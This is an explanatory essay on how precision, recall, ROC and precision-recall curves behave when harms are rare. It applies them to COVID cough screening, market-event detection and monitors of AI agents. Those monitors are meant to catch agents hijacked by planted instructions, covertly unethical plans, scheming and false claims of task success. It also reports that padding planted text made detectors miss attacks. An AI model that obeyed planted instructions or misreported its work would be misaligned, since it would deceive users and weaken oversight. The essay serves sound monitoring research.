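On a fixed data set, precision-recall and ROC curves contain the same information, as Davis and Goadrich (2006) prove in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*. Given the numbers of harmful and harmless cases, a point on the ROC curve determines the counts of true and false positives and negatives, and therefore the precision. A point on the precision-recall curve also determines these counts, except at zero recall, where there are no true positives from which to calculate the false positives. A reader can therefore convert a published precision-recall curve into an ROC curve, but only if the paper also reports the share of harmful cases in the test set.

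Davis and Goadrich also prove that one detector's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve does too. Since ROC curves don't depend on prevalence, such a detector does at least as well at every prevalence, and the ranking of two detectors can change with prevalence only if their ROC curves cross.

When two detectors' curves cross, AUROC and AUPRC can rank the detectors in opposite orders. In a constructed example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, the first detector has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the second has an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. The first detector ranks over half of the positives near the top but does poorly on the rest. The second ranks positives higher on average, but its top-ranked cases are mostly negatives.

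The correspondence also shows how to join points on a precision-recall plot. If the numbers of true and false positives change in proportion between two thresholds, precision follows a curve that lies below the straight line between the two points. Davis and Goadrich give a case with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives in which the only known point is a recall of 2% at 100% precision. Joining it to the ends of the plot with straight lines gives an area of 0.50, but the correct area is 0.031. A language-model judge that answers only yes or no gives a single point, so almost all of any area computed from it comes from the interpolation.

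### The dispute over which curve to use

Davis and Goadrich warned that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommended precision-recall plots for imbalanced data in general. They simulated two classifiers, both with an AUROC of 0.8. The first performed well among its highest-scored examples, while the second found most positives only after producing many false alarms. At one threshold, the second found 500 of 1,000 positives at an FPR of 16%. With 1,000 negatives, that meant 160 false positives and a precision of about 75%. With 10,000 negatives, it meant 1,600 false positives and a precision of about 25%. The ROC plot was the same in both cases, but the precision-recall plot showed both the drop in precision and that the first classifier was better.

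They then re-examined published tools that search genomes for microRNA genes, which produce short regulatory molecules. On the original test set, where 7% of the candidates were real, a tool called RNAmicro had an AUROC of 0.858 and an AUPRC of 0.559. On a second set built from a worm's genome, where 0.8% were real, its AUROC rose to 0.886 and its AUPRC fell to 0.054. The negatives also changed from shuffled sequences to real stretches of the genome, so the change in prevalence was not the only cause. RNAmicro had the best AUROC of the five tools on this second set, but a tool with an AUROC of 0.772 had twice RNAmicro's AUPRC.

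The recommendation spread widely, and opposition to it has grown. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC the better measure when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who argued for the precision-recall curve, not the area under it. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for classifying rare cases, still gives the advice and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for it.

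McDermott and colleagues' own argument starts from a way of writing the two areas. Pick a harmful case at random, set the threshold t at its score, and note the FPR and the alert rate there. Averaging over all harmful cases gives

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t),

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / alert rate(t)].

AUROC and AUPRC both penalize false positives, but AUPRC divides the penalty by the alert rate, so false positives count for more at strict thresholds, where the detector flags few cases. A second theorem restates this for single ranking errors. When a harmless case ranks just above a harmful one, swapping them raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more the nearer the pair is to the top.

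This weighting is more uneven at low prevalence. For the detector in the table at 1 in 1,000, the alert rate is 2.1% at 90% recall and 0.093% at 50% recall, so a false positive at the stricter threshold weighs about 23 times as much. On a balanced set, the alert rates are 46% and 25%, and the ratio is only 1.8. An AUPRC from an enriched set therefore lacks most of the emphasis on top-scoring cases that people choose it for.

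The third theorem concerns groups with different prevalence. If harm is rare enough in one group, and that group's scores are accurate probabilities, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the other group. McDermott and colleagues simulated this with two groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive. At each step, a program tried 15 random reshuffles of the scores and kept the one with the highest overall AUROC or AUPRC. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved the high-prevalence group and made the other worse.

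On four public data sets about income, reoffending, law school and hospital patients, the effect was weaker than in the simulation. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, and AUPRC favored the higher-prevalence group more clearly as the difference in prevalence grew. The simulation gives reason for concern about harm detectors that serve several languages or age groups, but the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

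Richardson and colleagues responded to Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulation by building a similar pair of classifiers and measuring the area under only the part of the ROC curve where the FPR is below 10%. This partial area separated the good classifier from the bad one and, unlike AUPRC, stayed the same at every mix of positives and negatives. They argue that the ROC plot hides nothing, since anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from it.

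Statisticians who work on medical prediction have also defended AUROC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, review 32 measures and find no reason to call AUROC misleading when the condition is rare. They argue that critics confuse rarity with the cost of errors, which AUROC was never meant to measure. They list AUROC among the measures essential to report, together with a measure of clinical usefulness, but add that no AUROC, however high, shows that a model is useful.

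Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that people reviewing a harm detector's flags need to know its precision, and that an AUROC of 0.8 gives little idea of it. But the precision-recall plot accurately predicts later performance, as they claim, only if the test set has the same proportion of harmful cases as live use. On an enriched set, the ROC curve is safer because it still applies at the live base rate. McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not at stake, and AUROC where misses are worse or nobody yet knows how the model will be used. A misuse detector whose flags go to a small review team is closer to the first case, while a detector of users in danger of suicide is closer to the second.

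### The left edge of the ROC plot

AUROC also gives little weight to the thresholds that are useful for rare harms. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, these thresholds have an FPR of around 0.1% or less. That region takes up a thousandth of the width of an ROC plot, so it can add at most 0.001 to the area.

Suppose the detector in the table is unchanged except that 1% of harmless conversations, perhaps violent crime fiction, now score higher than every harmful one. Its AUROC falls only from 0.991 to 0.983. But at the threshold with 50% recall, the FPR rises from 0.043% to 1%, and precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 drops from 54% to 4.8%. No threshold gives a precision above 7.8%. Brabec and colleagues note that regions of high FPR with no practical importance can dominate AUROC, and they draw the FPR axis on a logarithmic scale to make the low-FPR region visible.

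Many researchers instead report recall at a fixed low FPR. They set the threshold so that the detector flags at most, say, 1% of harmless cases, then report the share of harmful cases it catches. Like the ROC curve it comes from, this figure does not depend on prevalence. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to research on privacy attacks, where Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that attacks could look strong on average accuracy yet identify nobody at a realistic threshold.

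Chegini and colleagues tested whether safety classifiers do better when they reason in writing before giving a verdict. Across nine safety benchmarks, a fine-tuned language model was more accurate with reasoning, but its recall at an FPR of 1% was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1 whether the verdict was right or wrong. One safe message went from a 9% probability of being unsafe to 99%. Raising the threshold enough to remove such false alarms also removes most true detections, as with the crime fiction. On one benchmark, the reasoning classifier caught 97.4% of harmful cases at its default threshold and none at an FPR of 1%.

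The gap also appears in monitors for AI agents. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that reads a model's internal activations had an AUROC of 0.957 but a recall of only 64% with the FPR limited to 5%. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports recall at an FPR of 1% alongside AUROC, on the grounds that this recall can matter more than AUROC when monitoring is costly.

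The choice of FPR is often a convention, and 1% is too high for many harms. For the detector in the table, the options at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 are these:

| FPR limit | Recall | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 84% | 7.8% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 35% | 78% |

Van Calster and colleagues make a related objection to partial areas, which also depend on a cut-off. They point out that the lowest acceptable specificity depends on the prevalence and on the recall achieved at that specificity, so nobody can set it in advance for all uses. The same criticism applies to recall at a fixed FPR, though a paper can reduce the problem by reporting recall at several FPR limits.

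Low FPR limits also require many harmless test cases. With 500, the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% must be above every harmless case's score, so one unusual conversation determines the result. With 10,000, ten harmless cases can score above the threshold. The threshold should be set on separate data, so the FPR on the test set may differ from the target. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a threshold intended to give an FPR of 10% gave 11.4% on one benchmark.

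### Recomputing the precision-recall curve

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) adjusts the precision-recall curve itself. The paper studies credit-card fraud, where the share of fraudulent payments can change tenfold from one day to the next. A fraud detector's AUPRC had fallen over time along with the fraud rate, and it was unclear from the AUPRC alone whether the detector had got worse. The paper therefore chooses a reference prevalence and computes the prevalence-adjusted precision for it at every threshold, with a formula equivalent to Brabec and Machlica's weights. This gives a calibrated precision-recall curve and a calibrated average precision. For the detector in the table, a reference prevalence of 1 in 1,000 lowers the average precision from 0.99 on the balanced set to 0.52.

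In a test on a million artificial cases, lowering the share of positives from 50% to 0.1% made the ordinary scores fall steeply but barely moved the calibrated ones. Making the classes harder to tell apart lowered the calibrated scores smoothly, so the correction does not hide a real loss of quality. On real fraud data, the formula gave nearly the same result as discarding cases at random to reach the reference mix and averaging over 1,000 repetitions.

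The reference prevalence has to be realistic because it can change how models rank. Siblini and colleagues compared how different measures rank 30 models on each of several hundred public data sets. In the four sets with fewer than 1% positives, average precision calibrated to a prevalence of 50% ranked the models more like AUROC than like ordinary average precision. Brabec and colleagues give an example of two classifiers whose ROC curves cross, in which the assumed prevalence determines which classifier has the larger AUPRC. For a planned deployment, Siblini and colleagues advise using the lowest prevalence the operator expects, which gives the worst case. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on finding interpretable features in language models, applies the same prevalence correction to F1.

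Calibration cannot supply information that the test set lacks. Calibrating from a balanced set to a base rate of 1 in 1,000 gives each false positive 999 times the weight of a true positive. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations, a threshold that catches 250 harmful ones has a calibrated precision of 100% if it flags no harmless ones and 20% if it flags one. The table gives 54%, but a test set of this size cannot produce any value between 20% and 100% at that threshold.

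Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (2015), take a different approach and change the axes. They object that the precision-recall plot lacks the convenient properties of the ROC plot: a random detector's line moves with the prevalence, straight lines between points are wrong, and the area has no useful meaning. Their baseline is a detector that flags everything, which has a precision of π and a recall of 1. They rescale both axes so that a value equal to π becomes 0 and a perfect value stays 1:

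precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision),

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall).

On a precision-recall-gain plot, points can correctly be joined by straight lines, the detector that flags everything always sits in the same corner, and the area under the curve is related to the F1 a user can expect over a range of thresholds. When Flach and Kull compared 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks, the model with the largest area differed between this plot and the ordinary precision-recall plot in 24% of the tasks.

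For rare harms, though, the rescaling can hide low precision. Williams shows that precision gain equals 1 − FPR/TPR, which does not depend on prevalence, while recall gain does. At 90% recall and an FPR of 2%, precision gain is 0.978 at any prevalence, and recall gain is 0.9999 at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. At that prevalence, the detector's point is almost in the perfect corner of the plot, although only 4.3% of its flags are correct. Siblini and colleagues conclude that the area under this curve is hardly usable when positives are extremely rare, because nearly every value is close to 1.

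## Benchmark experiments that vary the share of harmful cases

The tables so far use an invented detector whose scores follow two bell curves. Real detectors produce less smooth distributions. Several research groups have tested real detectors on enriched sets and then worked out how they would perform if harmful cases were rarer. Some discard cases until the test set has the mix they want, then measure again. Others measure recall and FPR once, on the full test set, and put them into the precision formula with a lower π.

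### Thinning out the positives

The simplest experiment comes from medicine. Han, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Sounds of COVID-19*, built an app that collected recordings of people coughing, breathing and reading a sentence aloud, along with their COVID-19 test results. They trained a neural network to detect infection and tested it on 100 infected and 100 uninfected participants. Recall was 65% and the false positive rate was 31%. From the pool of test participants, they then drew new groups with only 20%, 10% or 5% infected.

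| Share infected | AUROC | Precision | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 68% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 34% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 19% | 4.3 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 9.9% | 9.1 |

AUROC barely moved, as expected from the algebra. Han and colleagues call this a promising result for real-world screening. They did not report precision, so the last two columns are calculated from the balanced group's recall and FPR at each mix. At 5% prevalence, the model would wrongly flag nine people for each infected person it found. The paper cites estimates of COVID-19 prevalence from 0.12% to 33% worldwide, and at 0.12% only about 1 flag in 400 would be correct.

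An experiment like this checks the arithmetic on real scores and measures how much precision drops for one particular detector. The infected and uninfected people in the 5% group came from the same app as those in the balanced group, so only the proportions changed. The experiment therefore cannot show how the detector would perform in use on other groups, such as airport passengers or chest clinic patients, who might cough quite differently.

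### Hijacked agents at attack rates of 1% to 10%

Abbasi and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this type on AI agents. In the attacks they study, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. The detector scores the log of each finished session, and sessions that trigger an alert go to an analyst.

Their main benchmark, AgentDrift, has 12,536 synthetic sessions in which agents handle email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. A version of the language model Llama 3.3 wrote the sessions. The test set has 831 hijacked sessions and 825 harmless ones, of which 600 are ordinary and 225 are hard negatives. Attacks make up about half of the test set, and the study also reports results for attack rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%.

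The detectors use different inputs. A simple logistic regression uses ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as how many tools it called and how long the tools' replies were. A larger one adds the number of calls to each tool. A small recurrent neural network processes the tool calls in order, and a text classifier takes the full text of the log. The study also includes AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request. Abbasi and colleagues ran it once with Llama 3.3 and once with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

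The trained detectors used the threshold that caught 80% of the training attacks, with no adjustment on the test data. The monitor used its released rule, which flags a session if any step looks suspicious.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Precision at 1% | Precision at 2% | Precision at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 24% |
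| Regression on behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 31% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 13% | 24% | 63% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 3.7% | 7.3% | 30% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 24% |
| Text classifier | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The study reports precision at a 2% attack rate, and the figures for 1% and 10% are calculated from recall and the false positive rate. The larger regression has an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate it produces 12.2 false alerts for each true one. Of every 1,000 sessions, 20 contain a hijack, and the regression catches about 15 of them while also flagging about 188 harmless sessions. At an attack rate of 1 in 1,000, its precision would be 0.4%.

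The recurrent network's AUROC is only 0.057 higher, but its precision when 2% of sessions are harmful is three times as high because it flags less than a quarter as many harmless sessions. Some of that advantage comes from its threshold, which was meant to give 80% recall but turned out stricter and gave 68% on the test data.

### Which harmless cases the test contains

At a 2% attack rate, the larger regression's precision ranges from 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary to 3.9% if all are hard negatives. The 7.6% in the table is for the benchmark's mix, in which 27% of the harmless sessions are hard negatives. Nobody knows whether the share in a real company's logs is close to 27%.

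Hard negatives can matter as much as prevalence. If all the harmless sessions were ordinary, attacks would have to fall from 2% of sessions to about 0.6% to lower precision from 11.7% to 3.9%. A reader who knows the exact attack rate but nothing about the harmless sessions could still misjudge precision by a factor of three.

The COVID-19 study contains a similar contrast, although Han and colleagues present it as a difference between groups of patients. The model wrongly flagged 15% of uninfected people without symptoms and 44% of uninfected people with symptoms, such as a cough from another illness. With 5% of people infected and recall at 65%, precision would be 19% if none of the uninfected people had symptoms and 7% if all of them did. People with symptoms are presumably more likely to use such a test.

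Some cases are hard to classify. AgentDrift includes sessions in which someone planted instructions but the agent did not follow them. The larger regression flagged 21.8% of these sessions. Abbasi and colleagues scored these sessions separately and left them out of the precision figures. An analyst might want to know about a failed attack or might regard the alert as noise, and the detector's precision depends on whether such alerts count as correct.

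### A text classifier that learned the benchmark

The text classifier in the table flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions, so its measured FPR is zero and the formula gives 100% precision at any attack rate.

Part of the problem is sample size, since zero false alarms among 825 sessions is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 0.4%. Abbasi and colleagues therefore give a lower bound of 77% for precision at a 2% attack rate. At an attack rate of 1 in 1,000, an FPR of 0.4% would leave precision at 16%.

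The larger problem is that the classifier learned traces of the template that generated each category of AgentDrift sessions. For example, the token "2026" occurs in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions, in under 5% of the hijacked ones and in none of the hard negatives. Removing all digits changed AUROC by at most 0.001, so the classifier had many other such clues.

Abbasi and colleagues then tested the detectors on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of five commercial language models on office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. After training on AgentDrift, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.520 on AgentDojo, close to guessing, and flagged nothing at its old threshold. When they trained it on AgentDojo itself, AUROC rose to 0.996, but that score is misleading because five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones. A rule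 that only searches for those phrases scores 0.998.

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The larger regression flagged 22.4% of harmless AgentDojo sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so at a 2% attack rate about 2% of its flags would be correct. Adjusting the AgentDrift result for prevalence would have predicted a precision of 7.6%. That adjustment assumes recall and false positive rate stay the same on new data, but here both reflected patterns specific to one generator.

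Smaller changes also made the detectors worse. Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names in the AgentDrift test sessions to imitate a company whose agents use tools the detector has never seen. The recurrent network's FPR rose from 4.5% to 74%, and its AUROC fell to 0.674, below the 0.830 of the simple regression, which ignores tool names. In a separate test, they added 1,200 characters of padding to the attacker's planted text. Recall fell from 77% to 3% for the larger regression and from 68% to zero for the recurrent network, because both had learned to associate short tool replies with attacks. Abbasi and colleagues did not test whether agents would still obey the padded instructions.

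### A monitor that worked on both benchmarks

AlignmentCheck needed no training on either benchmark, and with Llama 3.3 it ranked AgentDojo sessions well (AUROC 0.930). Its released rule flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, those rates give a precision of 9.6% (95% interval 7.1% to 14.1%).

With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AUROC was almost the same, at 0.934, but the rule flagged only 3.8% of harmless sessions, and precision was 32% when 2% of sessions were harmful. The interval is wide, from 20% to 59%, because AgentDojo has only 392 harmless sessions, of which the rule flagged about 15. On AgentDrift, the same rule and model flagged 31% of harmless sessions and precision was 5.4%, so an operator's view of the monitor would have depended heavily on which benchmark they used.

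These results may also overstate AlignmentCheck's performance a little. Meta had tested the prompt on AgentDojo before releasing it, and the AgentDrift sessions may resemble Llama 3.3's own output, since a version of that model wrote them.

### Restating results at 8%

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict that an agent's plan will turn unethical. It consists of 1,000 paired runs in academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. For each pair, GPT-5-mini wrote an ethical and an unethical way of doing the same task, and the monitor sees the unethical one only up to the step before the first openly wrong action. In one example, a professor introduces a grading rubric, calibration sessions for the teaching assistants and a final grade review that the professor controls, secretly planning to use the review to raise the grades of chosen students. Only 3 of 15 models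 recognised that the plan would turn unethical.

The main score is F1 on equal numbers of ethical and unethical runs. Two small models, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, average 0.667, the same score a program would get by flagging every run. The larger gpt-oss-120B scores 0.455 and appears much worse.

*PreAct-Bench* then recalculates precision assuming that 8% of runs are unethical. Flagging every run now gives a precision of 8% and an F1 of 0.15. gpt-oss-120B has a precision of 90% and a recall of 38%, so its F1 would be about 0.53, which is now higher than the F1 from flagging everything. The paper sets two targets it calls lenient. A monitor should miss at most 25% of unethical runs and have a precision of at least 70% at the 8% rate.

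| Model | Unethical runs missed | Precision at 8% | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 35% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 31.8% | 45% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 89% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 90% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% | not determined |

No model in the paper's main comparison met both targets. Gemma3-27B missed few unethical runs but flagged about 14% of the ethical ones, and the other models missed too many unethical runs. Some came close, and a few met both targets in single domains. On academic tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 missed 22% of the unethical runs and raised no false alarms.

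The last column shows precision at a lower base rate, calculated using the FPR implied by each model's recall and precision. For GPT-5.4, the result is 100% at any base rate, which is no more believable than it was for the text classifier. Even with 1,000 ethical runs in the test, zero false alarms would be compatible with an FPR as high as 0.3%, which would give a precision of about 19% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

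The 8% figure is roughly the share of chatbot queries that are malicious, based on two collections of real conversations, ToxicChat and WildChat. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges in a footnote that users ask for bad things at a different rate than models do them, and uses the figure as the closest available proxy. There is little reason to expect the two rates to be close. A model that refuses most malicious requests would misbehave far less often than its users, and covert plans like those in the benchmark would be rarer still.

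*StepShield* (2026) tests detectors of rogue agents on a set in which 8.1% of runs are rogue, which it describes as a realistic base rate. At that rate, a language-model judge with 95.4% recall and a false positive rate of 5.6% has 60% precision. A guard that looks for fixed patterns catches 86% of rogue runs but also flags 78% of harmless ones, so its precision is 8.9%, barely above the 8.1% expected from picking runs at random. If 1 run in 1,000 were rogue, the judge's precision would be 1.7%, with about 59 false alarms for each rogue run it caught.

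### Recall under a strict limit on false alarms

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, studied what they call hidden intentions, such as undisclosed product placement or flattery meant to keep a user engaged. To make detection as easy as possible, they had language models produce equal numbers of responses that openly displayed these behaviours and responses that did not. They conclude that auditing for rare manipulation is impractical unless the false positive rate is extremely low, and that neither larger judges nor judges that reason before answering solved the problem.

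*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures monitors' recall at fixed false positive rates on types of failure their training did not cover. Commercial safety classifiers have been trained on nearly every known failure, so the team trained its own on a restricted set of conversations. It then tested them on seven types of failure left out of that set, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, scheming and lying about the result of a tool call. The team set each threshold so that a chosen share of 2,160 safe conversations scored above it.

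With 1% of safe conversations flagged, a classifier built on the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 caught 90.8% of harmful conversations similar to its training data. On the seven unfamiliar failures it caught 38.8% on average. The average hides a range from 82.7%, for replies that try to control the user, to zero for insecure computer code. At a stricter limit of 0.5%, average recall was 33.7%. For a million conversations of which 1,000 are harmful, that implies the following:

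| FPR limit | Recall | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 337 | 4,995 | 6.3% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 388 | 9,990 | 3.7% |
| 2% | 44.1% | 441 | 19,980 | 2.2% |

At the strictest FPR limit, 0.5%, reviewers would read about 15 false alarms for each real case, and two-thirds of the harmful conversations would go unflagged. Raising the limit to 2% catches 104 more harmful conversations but adds 14,985 false alarms, or 144 for each one. For half of the flags to be correct at a recall of 33.7%, the FPR would have to be about 0.034%. That is less than one false alarm among the 2,160 safe conversations, so this test set is too small to confirm it.

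The table also assumes that live harmless traffic resembles those 2,160 conversations. Feng and colleagues found that false positives can rise sharply when it doesn't. To raise recall, they added a measure of how far a conversation's internal activations lie from those of the safe training conversations. Average recall rose from 38.8% to 44.8% at the same 1% limit. But when they translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the combined detector flagged 98.4% of them, while the original classifier flagged none.

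Suppose 1% of an operator's harmless traffic were as unfamiliar to the detector as the Swahili conversations. The combined detector's overall FPR would then roughly double to 2%. Its precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would drop from 4.3% to 2.2%, below the plain classifier's 3.7%, because the added false positives would outweigh the extra recall. This case was easy to repair. After Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the data that define what is familiar, the detector flagged only 7.6% of the Swahili set. An operator can do the same for each unfamiliar kind of harmless traffic, but only after noticing it.

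### A fixed number of reviews

An experiment can also fix the number of cases that people will read. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task when it has not, for instance by telling a customer that a refund is on its way when the database holds no record of one. The data are 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a customer-service simulation that checks the final state of the database. They include 616 false successes and 8,146 true ones, and in most of the remaining runs the agent admitted that it had failed.

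Advani trained a small classifier on the words in each run and ranked the runs by its score. If reviewers read the top 10%, they find 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs they read are false alarms. If they read the top 5%, they find 51% with 72% precision, and if they read the top 20%, they find 89% with 31% precision.

Precision times the flag rate, divided by recall, gives the prevalence in the pool that Advani tested. For the classifier, this is 7% at all three flag rates, which matches 616 false successes among 8,762 true and false successes combined. The pool therefore excludes honest failures, which a live detector would also have to score unless some other check had already removed them.

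Advani compares the classifier with the best language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which finds 13% of false successes at a 10% flag rate with a precision of 58%. This precision isn't directly comparable with the classifier's 50% because the two were measured at different prevalences. The same calculation for the judge gives a prevalence of about 45%. Advani had tested the judges on a smaller set, with roughly 95 false successes and 105 true ones, where picking runs at random would be right almost half of the time. At a prevalence of 7%, the judge's precision is about 11%.

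The enriched set also limits the judge's recall. If 45% of the runs are false successes, reviewers who read 10% of the runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, however good the judge is. The judge is probably much worse than the classifier, because its AUROC never exceeded 0.65, while the classifier's was 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks, and AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes. But the two rows of the comparison describe different populations, and Advani does not adjust for that.

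### How the assumed rates compare

Most of the rates that these studies call realistic lie between 2% and 10%, and they have quite different origins.

| Study | Harmful share in the test | Rate used for precision | Origin of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues | 50% and 85% | 1% to 10% | Assumption, with a floor set by the size of the test |
| *PreAct-Bench* | 50% | 8% | Malicious queries from chatbot users |
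| *StepShield* | 8.1% | 8.1% | The test set's own mix |
| Advani, classifier | 7% | 7% | Runs of eight model families on a benchmark |
| Advani, judge | about 45% | about 45% | A sample balanced on purpose |

Advani's 7% is the only one that comes from counting how often agents went wrong, but it comes from a single benchmark and varies widely within it. False successes make up about 10% of the airline and retail runs but only 15 of the 4,050 telecom runs (0.4%). Advani suggests that the telecom rate may be lower because the simulated customer can check the agent's work, but the cause is uncertain because the benchmark has only one domain of this type. If the classifier kept the same recall and FPR in every domain, about 60% of its flags would be correct on airline and retail runs and about 5% on telecom runs.

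OpenAI estimates that 1 in 2,000 ChatGPT messages shows signs of suicidal thoughts, an even lower rate. At that rate, the larger regression in the hijacking study would have a precision of 0.2%, and the judge in *StepShield* 0.8%.

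## Measurements in real populations, and when recall itself shifts

In the benchmark experiments, researchers set the mix of harmful and harmless cases. A harder test is to run one detector on several real populations and check which of its flags were right. This is seldom possible, because someone has to know the truth about every flagged case. One example comes from financial markets, where governments publish the release times of economic news, and others come from hospitals, where patients' records usually show later who was ill.

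### One detector on three calendars

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, studied a program that looks for moments when economic news moves the US stock market. It reports an event if the price of E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts that track a US share index, moves far enough in two minutes. Huang and colleagues compared each reported event with the official announcement dates.

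They ran the program on three sets of candidate dates. The first was the meeting calendar of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, where every date has an announcement. The second was the first Friday of each month, when the jobs report usually appears, and the third was business days 6 to 16 of each month, which usually include the day of the inflation report. The recall and FPR below follow from their counts.

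| Candidate dates | Number | Prevalence | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed meetings | 140 | 100% | 90% | no dates to measure it on | 100% |
| First Fridays | 200 | 82% | 68% | 31% | 91% |
| Business days 6–16 | 1,569 | 10.5% | 66% | 35% | 18.3% |

On the business days, 487 of the 596 events the program reported were false, so its precision was 18.3%. The prevalence formula gives a close estimate, 17.7%. Someone who had validated the program on Fed meetings and first Fridays, and assumed its precision would stay the same, would have expected about 95.5%.

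The FPR is high because of a programming mistake. The program divides the price move over two minutes by the typical move over one second, and reports an event if the result exceeds ten. That sounds strict, but a price that wanders at random drifts further the longer it has, in proportion to the square root of the time. A typical two-minute move is therefore already √120, or about 11, times a typical one-second move, and ordinary fluctuations often pass the threshold. For a bell curve the chance is

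FPR = 2(1 − Φ(10/√120)) = 36.1%,

where Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. Huang and colleagues confirmed the figure by simulation. The mistake could not show on the Fed's calendar, where every date had an announcement.

They also simulated a corrected version that includes the square root and flags moves of more than three standard deviations. Its FPR is 0.27%. When 2% of the simulated windows contained real events, precision was 5.3% for the faulty program and 88.2% for the corrected one.

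Huang and colleagues calculated the 17.7% using the recall measured on the business days themselves, so it is not a pure forecast. With the 90% recall from Fed meetings, the formula would have given 22.6%. With both rates from the first Fridays, it would have given 20.6%, but that calculation depends on only 36 Fridays without a jobs report, 11 of which the program flagged. The true FPR on such Fridays could plausibly be from 18% to 47%, which puts the predicted precision between 14% and 31%. All of these predictions are much closer to the actual precision than 95.5% is.

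Without the official calendar, nobody could have counted the errors. Across the three sets, the program reported 844 events, 498 of them false. It picked every event because of a large price move, so the false events look like real ones. Their average price response also grew over time, as the response to real news does. A company that studies flagged conversations to learn how people misuse its chatbot has the same difficulty telling false flags from real misuse.

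False flags can also make the patterns such a company finds look either weaker or stronger. When Huang and colleagues measured the market's reaction five seconds after an announcement, the false events made it look smaller in basis points (hundredths of a percent), at 0.48 instead of 0.79, but larger as a share of the total move over two hours, at 0.082 instead of 0.068.

This is strong evidence for the arithmetic but weak evidence about harm detectors, because it comes from one futures contract and one simple kind of detector. The official list covers only three types of announcement, so a sharp move caused by other news counts as a false positive. Huang and colleagues could also derive the FPR mathematically, because quiet prices behave roughly like a random walk. Nobody has a comparable formula for harmless conversations, so operators of harm detectors have to measure the rate.

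### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Medicine has been measuring how detectors perform in use for longer than any other field. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, affects a few percent of hospital patients, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a patient-records software company, offers a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

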